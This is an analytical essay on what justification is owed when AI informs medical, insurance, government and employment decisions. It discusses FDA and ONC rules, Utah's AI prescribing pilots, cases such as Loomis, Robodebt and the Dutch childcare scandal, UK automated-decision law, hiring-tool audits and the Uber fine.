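- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace her judgement.
- It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from 29 January. It recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the intended patients and the inputs, and by describing in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how well the software performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the doctor should also see the relevant facts and any missing data. The FDA expects this however complex or secret the software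 is.

The guidance gives the example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and clearly stated its purpose. It still fails the fourth condition, because the doctor can't see which facts it took from the patient's record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The condition therefore requires a track record as well as reasons for the particular recommendation.

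The FDA also considers how much time the doctor has. Doctors are unlikely to review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency, so software that sounds an alarm for sepsis is a device however well it explains its output. A tool that estimates the long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood tests may not be regulated as a device, but a version that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is. The FDA hasn't said where it draws the line between the two, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

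Of the four uses in the first table, image reading and sepsis alerts therefore remain under FDA oversight. A treatment recommendation can fall outside that oversight if the decision isn't urgent and the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA no longer insists that the software offer several options. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when software recommends only one antibiotic, if that is the only clinically appropriate choice and the other conditions are met.

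This division makes sense in principle, because the regulator looks for evidence where the doctor can't judge for herself. But it assumes that a doctor who can review the basis will do so, and will notice if something is wrong. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had the evidence on the screen and mostly missed it. A hospital that buys exempt software should therefore test it on its own patients, since the FDA may never have examined it.

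### The end of the federal label

Until now, hospitals could get some of the information for such a test from their health-record software. From January 2025, developers seeking federal certification for software with a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about the tool, known in the field as a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the change, these included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, its training data and its performance. The card didn't explain individual outputs, but a line on what a score predicts could have warned hospitals that were using cost as a proxy for need.

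The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has dropped the requirement. It published the rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Developers will also no longer have to show certifiers how they manage the risks of these tools, according to Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

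ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Most people who commented on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. Their argument is stronger. Clinicians can benefit from model cards they never open, just as nurses rely on the hospital's pharmacists to read drug safety data. ONC also can't rely on the FDA to check the safety of tools that are exempt from FDA review.

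Hospitals should save the existing cards before 28 December, write the 31 items into their contracts, and require updates whenever the developer changes the model. A large hospital can probably insist on this, but a small one may have to take what the supplier offers. It could still reasonably refuse to use a tool whose supplier won't say how it was tested.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is giving an AI system more independence as it builds a track record. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot, approved by the state in October 2026, in which AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

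Physician review protects patients only in the first stage, because from the 101st patient onwards the prescription goes out before anyone checks it. But both stages add to the record. The table shows how often physicians would find no serious errors by luck, for different true error rates.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
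| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

Each figure is (1 − error rate) raised to the power of the number of patients. When a test finds no errors, statisticians usually take the highest plausible error rate to be the one that would give such a result only 5% of the time. That rate is 3.0% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500, or roughly 3 divided by the number of patients.

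A first stage without a serious error would show that the AI isn't grossly incompetent, and 500 such cases would rule out an error rate of 1 in 100 with some confidence. Neither result is strong evidence about rare harms. If 100,000 people used the service, an error rate of 0.6% would mean about 600 serious errors. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

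These figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, an error rate of 1.2% is still plausible after 500 reviews that find no errors. The physicians also can't see a reaction that starts a week after the review, so the company needs to contact patients later and ask about reactions.

Errors that affect small groups of patients are also easy to miss. If one applicant in 20 has rosacea, a skin condition that can look like acne, the first 500 patients would include about 25 people with it. Finding no errors in those 25 cases would still be compatible with an error rate as high as 11% in that group.

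The weekly sample can find problems that appear later, for example after a change to the model, but it finds them slowly. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, five of them seriously wrong, and a physician checked 20 at random, she would find an error in only about one week in ten. By the time she found one, around 50 patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription. These figures are invented because the sample's size will depend on how many people sign up. Physicians would find errors sooner if they also checked every case where a patient complained or gave an unusual answer.

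Testing on 500 cases may be enough for acne creams, because most bad outcomes are mild, patients can stop using the cream, and signing up is voluntary. New doctors don't have to complete 3,000 cases without an error either, but they spend years under supervision, and a doctor who makes a mistake doesn't repeat it with every patient in the state, as an AI system could. Five hundred cases would be far too few for a blood thinner, where one error in 1,000 cases could kill a patient.

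Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, partly allows for such differences. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% of later ones at random. Even if the first 250 contain no errors, an error rate of 1.2% is still plausible, but a good record with one class of drug can't replace the initial review of another. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

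Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes certain rules for the acne service for 12 months but expressly declines to endorse the company's AI. Federal law still applies, and FDA guidance treats software that recommends treatment directly to patients as a device. Patients shouldn't take Utah's permission for the pilot as evidence that the AI is safe.

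### What to tell the patient

Informed consent lets patients weigh a treatment for themselves. Menon and colleagues summarise the American Medical Association's standard, under which the doctor explains the risks, benefits and alternatives in plain language, invites questions, and accepts a refusal. This duty concerns the treatment more than how the doctor came to recommend it. Doctors don't normally mention that they consulted a textbook, so it isn't obvious that they must mention an AI.

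Some places require by law that patients be told about AI. In Texas, since 1 January 2026, health-care providers must tell patients when they use AI in their care, by the day of treatment except in an emergency. Where no such law applies, a sensible test is whether knowing about the AI could change the patient's choice. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, found that it often could. They asked Americans to choose between an AI clinic and a human specialist for an imagined illness, and 47% chose the AI. More people chose it if their doctor told them it had proved more accurate. Most real patients face a less stark choice, because they deal with a doctor rather than directly with the AI.

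The doctor should say most when she can't explain the output and the treatment depends on it. She might put it like this:

> A computer program recommends the newer drug for you. In a trial, 70 out of 100 patients improved when their doctors used the program, compared with 60 out of 100 when their doctors didn't. I can't tell you why it chose this drug. I've checked that it's safe with your other medicines, and the main risk is nausea. The older drug is also a reasonable choice, and I'd be happy to prescribe it instead.

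This gives the patient the track record, what the doctor has checked herself, and a real alternative. A heat map or a list of percentages would add little. If the doctor has no trial or comparable record to cite, she shouldn't recommend the drug based only on the program's output.

### When an insurer refuses to pay

An insurer that relies on an AI system to refuse coverage needs to show that the system has a good record and give reasons for the refusal, as a lender does when it refuses a loan. The patient's doctor should be able to respond to those reasons. American rules for employers' health plans already require the refusal letter to give the specific reason, the part of the plan it is based on and the way to appeal. If the insurer considers the treatment medically unnecessary, it must also explain its clinical judgement or offer to do so free of charge. The FDA's test adds no protection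 for these patients, because the Cures Act excludes software that decides eligibility for health benefits from the definition of a device.

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in this role. In a pilot called WISeR, companies in six states use it to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports figures from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%, so the clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

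This figure shows that a request the AI declines to approve is more likely than not to deserve approval, at least in the clinicians' judgement, so the AI's output can't serve as a reason for refusing. The figure isn't the AI's error rate, because if the companies designed the AI to approve the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person, they should expect many reversals. It also doesn't show how many of the remaining refusals were wrong, and the companies earn part of their pay from the money that refusals save. Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months, partly over denials that appeared to be inaccurate.

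An insurer that uses AI this way should have clinicians judge each doubtful request without seeing the AI's score, and pay them the same whatever they decide. It should also have outside doctors re-examine a random sample of the refusals. If the reviewers in Texas had gone along with the AI, 22 of every 100 requests would have been refused against a clinician's judgment.

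## What governments must show when AI informs public decisions

Public decisions need more justification than most private ones, because people can't take their case to another welfare office or court, and the state can enforce its decisions by taking money from their wages or putting them in prison. Officials also need legal authority. A bank may refuse a loan for any reason the law doesn't forbid, but an official can stop a payment only if a law gives her that power and its conditions are met.

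That requirement limits what an accurate score can justify. Suppose a statute lets an officer stop a benefit if the claimant hid income. Even if a fraud model is right about 95% of the claims it flags, a flag doesn't establish that this claimant hid income.

Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people want a justification, not just a cause, because they tend to see even simple systems as carrying the intentions and values of the institution that uses them.

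### The duty to give reasons

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that before an agency stops welfare payments, it must tell the recipients why and hear their side. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions. English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them, and judges do too where fairness demands it.

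If the reasons for a decision are missing, a court will usually cancel it and send it back to the agency, which may decide against the claimant again, this time with proper reasons. An English court can also infer that the agency had no good reason if everything else known about the case points to a different decision.

Courts give much less weight to reasons that an agency comes up with after its decision. American courts judge the decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and English courts are wary of explanations that first appear after someone sues. This matters for AI because attribution software can produce an explanation at any time. Suppose an officer stopped a payment because the score was high, and the agency calculates Shapley values for the court a year later. The values may accurately explain the score, but they aren't the officer's reasons, because she never saw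 them.

### Learned models and fixed rules

Five public systems come up often in arguments about AI in government. Three used weights derived from data, and the other two followed rules that people had written.

| Case | Kind of system | What nobody explained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin, 2016 | Formula fitted to data on past offenders | How the maker weighted the inputs | The sentence stood, with limits on future use |
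| Houston teachers, 2017 | Statistical model of pupils' test scores | How a teacher could check her score | A settlement ended dismissals based on unverifiable scores |
| Dutch childcare benefits, until about 2019 | Self-learning risk model | Why a family's file scored high | The government resigned and paid compensation |
| Michigan unemployment fraud, 2013–15 | Fixed rules | What the claimant had supposedly lied about | Refunds and a $20 million settlement |
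| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–19 | Fixed rules | How the program had calculated the debt | Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation |

Researchers also confuse the two kinds of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed highly cited papers on AI in government and found that in 31% of them, the system used to motivate the work was a different kind from the one studied. For example, a paper might open with the dangers of black boxes and then examine a rule-based benefits calculator. The distinction matters because anyone with access to a fixed rule can usually explain why it gave a particular result. When a government fails to explain such a result, the cause is secrecy, neglect or a very large number of rules.

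Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned the rating at sentencing and gave him six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't test a formula the company kept secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because he could check the answers used to calculate the score, and partly because the judge said the sentence would have been the same without it. The court ruled that judges could consider a score but not let it determine the sentence, and that they had to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence. Reports containing a score also had to warn judges about its limits.

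Nobody can check whether a judge has followed this remedy. A judge can see a "high risk" rating, decide on a long sentence and then justify it by citing the defendant's criminal record, perhaps without noticing the rating's influence.

Houston's school district used a company's secret model to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and dismissed some teachers over low scores. A federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. Correcting one teacher's score could change everybody else's, so the district didn't promptly fix mistakes. The judge thought that the company could keep its model secret, and that the proper remedy was for the district to stop using secret models to make such decisions.

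The teachers did better than Loomis largely because there was less evidence against them besides the score. Loomis's judge could still point to the crimes and the criminal record, while the district had little else to support its decision about a teacher whose case rested on her score. Before signing any file, an official can ask what evidence would remain without the score.

**Dutch childcare benefits.** The tax authority used a model to score applications by their risk of being inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model was self-learning, meaning that it adjusted itself as results came in, and it flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. An official then reviewed each flagged file by hand. The official received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call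 to ban racist algorithms* (2021). She therefore began the review suspecting a problem without knowing the reason, which made it harder to review the file fairly.

The model caused only part of the harm. The authority also read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error, and it had to show that its fraud system paid for itself. Amnesty International reports that parents spent years asking what they had done wrong and got no answer. An explanation of the score would have helped the reviewers, but the parents also needed someone to question the repayment rule.

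Michigan's software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when they didn't match. If a claimant gave the wrong answer or didn't reply in time, the software could find fraud by itself, with a penalty of four times the disputed amount. The state later reviewed 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and judged 85% of them wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, though they may have handled a different mix of cases, and even the lower rate is indefensible for fraud findings.

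Under Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency took people's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. In an invented example, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. The program divides her A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 of income to every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150, the program calculates an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 over the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

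She then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old. Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* describes the erroneous debts as indiscriminate and notes that they fell on people who were already badly off. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income couldn't establish a debt of this kind. It settled the following year for refunds, cancelled debts and compensation worth about A$1.8 billion in total, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

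Many people would have spotted the mistake if they had been told "we divided your annual income by 26". The Dutch reviewers could not have been given a similar explanation unless somebody first worked out what the model had learned. But fixed rules can also discriminate in ways that are easy to miss. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment. Such a rule may exclude women on maternity leave, although sex is not one of its criteria.

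### Pupils graded by their school's past results

England cancelled its exams in the summer of 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers sent in a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, feared that the teachers' grades were too generous and for most classes used a formula instead. If it had earlier exam results for every pupil, the formula was:

Share of pupils getting a grade = the school's past share + (share predicted for this year's pupils − share predicted for past pupils)

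The predictions came from pupils' earlier results and allowed for a stronger or weaker year group. Suppose 10% of a school's past maths pupils got an A*, the top grade. Based on their earlier results, 14% of this year's pupils would be expected to get an A*, compared with 12% of the past pupils. The school then gets 10 + 14 − 12 = 12%. In a class of 25 that is three A* grades, which go to the three highest-ranked pupils. The pupil ranked fourth can't get one, even if she would have earned it in the exam.

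The formula set about 39% of A-level grades lower than teachers had proposed. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools. Four days after the results came out, the government gave pupils their teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

Ofqual had a real problem to solve. Once the teachers' grades counted, the share of A* and A grades rose from about 25% the year before to about 38%, which was unfair to pupils from other years. Ofqual had also published its method in a report of more than 300 pages, with a formula that an expert could follow. But the only accurate reason it could give the pupil ranked fourth was that too few pupils at her school had done well in earlier years, which had very little to do with her.

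### The UK since February 2026

British law used to forbid most significant decisions taken solely by automated means. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this ban with what the ICO calls "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). The new rules are part of the UK GDPR, the country's version of the EU law, and took full effect on 5 February 2026.

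Article 22C applies to both public bodies and companies. If a decision uses personal data, has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and is made without meaningful human involvement, the organisation must give that person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then properly reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

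The Act doesn't say how detailed the information has to be. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from March, interprets the duty fairly strictly. The organisation must explain the actual outcome, and should say which factors contributed, whether profiling was involved and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. A privacy notice about how the system works in general isn't enough. An agency that can't find out these details about its own model would struggle to comply. The guidance was still a draft in August, when Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described a separate code that the ICO must write and courts will have to take into account.

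The Article 22C safeguards don't protect a claimant if an official plays a meaningful part in the decision. The Act tells organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result, so merely signing off that result shouldn't count as meaningful involvement. But ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify which kinds of involvement count. A broad definition would remove many decisions from Article 22C.

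In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an older rule fills part of this gap. The rule requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. It comes from Lord Diplock's judgment in a case, reported in 1977, between the education secretary and the council of Tameside, near Manchester. The newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools and had a few months to select pupils for them. The education secretary thought this couldn't be done because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so he ordered the council to go back to the previous plan. The House of Lords ruled against him because he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

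Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation needs information about the system as well as the case. How much she needs depends on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the output. For a fraud score, she might need to know what the score predicts, how often it is wrong for similar claims, and what it leaves out. To avoid duplicated work, the department could investigate these questions once, keep the answers up to date, and make sure officials know them before they sign anything.

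The Home Office's AI tools for asylum cases include one that summarises an applicant's interview and another that searches the department's information on the applicant's country. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) considers them under public law, data protection, human rights and equality law. In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. An officer who knows this has a strong reason to read the transcript before refusing someone asylum. If the officer relies on the summary alone, the refusal would be at risk under Huq's argument, even though a human made it.

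This argument is about how courts should apply *Tameside*, and courts may not go that far. The existing test is lenient. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that a public body mainly decides for itself how much to inquire, and that judges step in only if no reasonable body could have been satisfied with what it knew. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough where AI contributes a lot to a decision, and suggests closer review when important interests are at stake. Huq thinks the present test is adequate because it already demands more as officials rely more on a system, and information about the system becomes essential once they rely on it heavily. The Court of Appeal has also said that having the relevant information matters more when an official has wide discretion. Craig's approach would be safer for claimants, since a judge who knows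 little about AI may easily find a thin inquiry reasonable.

Even a generous *Tameside* duty would concern what the official knew and would not give the claimant a right to a letter. She would normally have to go to court within three months, and she would first have to know that AI was involved. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people often don't know. It called the law patchy and warned that some people would be harmed and have no redress. A duty to tell people when AI has influenced a decision would cost little and would let them use their other rights.

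### Choices that no accuracy score can settle

An AI's track record helps much less when ministers and councils choose rules, divide the budget and decide what to buy than when a benefit officer applies rules that somebody else has made. A good model might forecast that €10 million would either protect 400 homes from flooding or cut waiting times at a clinic by a month. It can be right or wrong about those effects, but not in the same sense about whether the homes matter more than the waiting times.

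Buying things looks more technical, but it involves the same kind of judgement. Suppose two companies bid for a school meals contract and get these scores out of 100:

| Bid | Price | Quality | Total if price counts 60% | Total if price counts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 78 | 75 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 76 | 77.5 |

Even if an AI system scored every bid for a public contract perfectly, the winner would still depend on how much weight each criterion gets. An elected official should justify those weights to the public before the bids arrive, so that nobody can choose them to favor a friend.

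Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, frames the general point as one of authority. Engineers can ask whether a system pursues its objectives well and safely, but the people living under it can also ask by what right somebody chose those objectives. Where nobody can explain each output, Abiri suggests publishing stable principles that state what a system is meant to do and what it won't do, giving short letters of reasons for serious decisions, and providing a predictable way to get a second look. The principles would have helped most in 2020, because Ofqual's formula put consistent national results ahead of the individual pupil, and the public only really argued about that choice after the grades were out.

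Albania has gone furthest in the other direction, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and said that it would gradually take over decisions on tenders, making them free of corruption. The legal change was smaller, because the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella is therefore a better test of whether software can prevent corruption in tenders than of whether a machine can hold public office. People still write the specifications, set the weights and maintain the system, and any of them could be corrupt. In December 2025 the head of the state agency that developed Diella was placed under house arrest over suspected tender-rigging. The suspicion may prove unfounded, but software that can't take bribes offers little protection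 if someone who can be bribed controls the criteria it applies.

### When an explanation makes people accept a ruling

Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe power is being used rightfully. Governments can increase that belief by explaining their decisions, and experiments suggest that increasing it this way isn't hard. Henning and Langenbach found in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

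Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group heard how the AI worked, another heard how it had reached its recommendation, and the third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust averaged 2.72 without and 3.60 with. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 among people who got no explanation, 4.46 among those who heard how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who heard how it had reached its recommendation.

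Fewer appeals can be a good thing. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one participant pointed out that an explanation may show you that you have no reason to appeal, while others called it the foundation of an appeal. These views are compatible, because a good explanation should discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones.

A fall in the average can't show whether this has happened. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds.

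| Explanation | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 right rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| One that only reassures people | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| One that helps people spot errors | 70 | 270 | 340 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals. Compared with giving no explanation, the reassuring one leaves 10 more people with a wrong ruling, and the informative one leaves 20 fewer.

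The Dublin results look more like reassurance. A person can't learn from a general account of how an AI works whether it made a mistake in her case, yet such an account lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an account of the recommendation itself. In the study, explanations worked mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect anyway, but someone who drops a good appeal because a letter was courteous loses the chance to overturn the decision, and she may never find out. The participants were imagining a case, though, and people facing a real eviction or prison sentence might be harder to reassure.

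Few evaluations would catch the problem. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of the research, found plenty of evidence on efficiency and task performance but much less on fairness or on whether people understood what had happened to them. A court could fill some of this gap before it adopts a standard explanation by giving volunteers a mix of sound and faulty rulings, each with the explanation attached, and counting how often they would appeal against the faulty ones.

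## What companies must justify in hiring, dismissal and strategy

A shop chooses its own forecasting software, loses money when the software orders too many winter coats, and sees the mistake by spring. A tested record of past forecasts is therefore enough justification for following the software. A rejected job applicant or dismissed driver bears a loss but had no say in choosing the system. The company may not even notice that it lost a good worker, because it never sees how well the person would have done. If a company closes a profitable plant because of a wrong forecast, the owners lose the plant's profits and the workers lose their jobs.

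### Hiring under Local Law 144

American employers can usually reject an applicant without giving a reason, whereas lenders must name the principal reasons for refusing credit. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires statistics about groups of applicants but not reasons for individual rejections.

New York City's AI hiring law covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates which qualifications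 and characteristics the tool assesses.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 225 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though it might be sued under other laws. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability.

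Few employers seem to publish audits or notices about their automated hiring tools. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* describes a study that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates among 267 employers with open jobs in the city. The other employers may not use such tools, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, and an outsider can't tell which. The city hasn't checked compliance closely either. In December 2025 the State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department.

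Newer state laws also do not require employers to give reasons for a rejection. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has banned employers since 1 January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to disclose their tools and data sources, but its legislators dropped a plan to make employers state the core reasons for an adverse decision.

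California's privacy rules on automated decisions let people ask about the logic behind a hiring or dismissal decision when software replaces or largely replaces human judgement. The rules apply from 1 January 2027, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. He sued Workday instead of the employers, so the case tests whether the supplier of a hiring tool can be liable for unequal results.

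In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue their age claim against Workday together. HR Dive (2026) reports that on 6 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin let applicants argue that Workday's screening tools had a disparate impact on older people, which doesn't require proof that the company meant to discriminate. In June she also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday can be directly liable for its part in screening people for employers. In July the court refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

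More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored or screened the great majority of the people who joined. It also argues that each employer chooses which features to use and that recruiters make the decisions. In experiments, however, people choosing candidates have often followed biased recommendations. The judge will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

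Workday may be right about many of these people, but an applicant who got a standard rejection email can't know whether software scored her. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so their reports could look the same even if the software had lowered older people's chances. Comparing rejection rates by age would be much more informative, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age. An employer can avoid this uncertainty by recording which outputs its recruiters saw for each applicant and what the recruiters did next.

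### Tools that look fair because they can't judge

Audits of language models that screen résumés have found bias in favour of different groups. Gao and colleagues tested a 2023 model that favoured white names, while the models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black and female candidates once the instructions included realistic details about the employer. An employer therefore can't rely on an audit of another model, or of the same model with different instructions.

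For *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2026) tested 13 versions of eight free AI services in mid-2025. Each service scored three invented résumés out of 100. Webster submitted each résumé without a name and under 18 names that suggested Black, Hispanic or white men and women. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the underqualified candidate 8 to 24 points lower when the résumé had a name, whichever group the name suggested. xAI's Grok 3 looked much fairer. For two of the three jobs, its average score for every group exactly matched its average for the nameless résumé.

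Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for jobs they didn't fit. The table shows the scores for a job as a human resources manager.

| Candidate's experience | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Managing a bank's call-centre team | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

Grok 3 treated the groups alike partly because it hardly distinguished between candidates. It was also easy to fool. For a job as a finance director, it gave a service worker's résumé 15 points but gave 92 to a similar résumé stuffed with finance terms, for example in a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. GPT-4o gave both résumés low scores and identified the stuffed one as a satirical or incoherent imitation.

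These were consumer services rather than hiring products, and newer models may judge better. But the usual audit still doesn't test whether a tool picks suitable candidates. A tool that picked them at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large audit under Local Law 144. Before relying on a tool, an employer should test it for bias and also submit some plainly unsuitable résumés and some stuffed with keywords, which takes an afternoon. Passing shows only that the tool can spot obvious mismatches, so the employer still needs to be able to tell a rejected applicant which requirement she didn't meet.

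### Dismissal and the Uber fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the GDPR, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits, and had told drivers too little about them. The case covers incidents from 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, said in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated because no human took part.

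Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that drivers could challenge them (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many drivers lost income. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine. As of October 2026, no court had given a final judgment.

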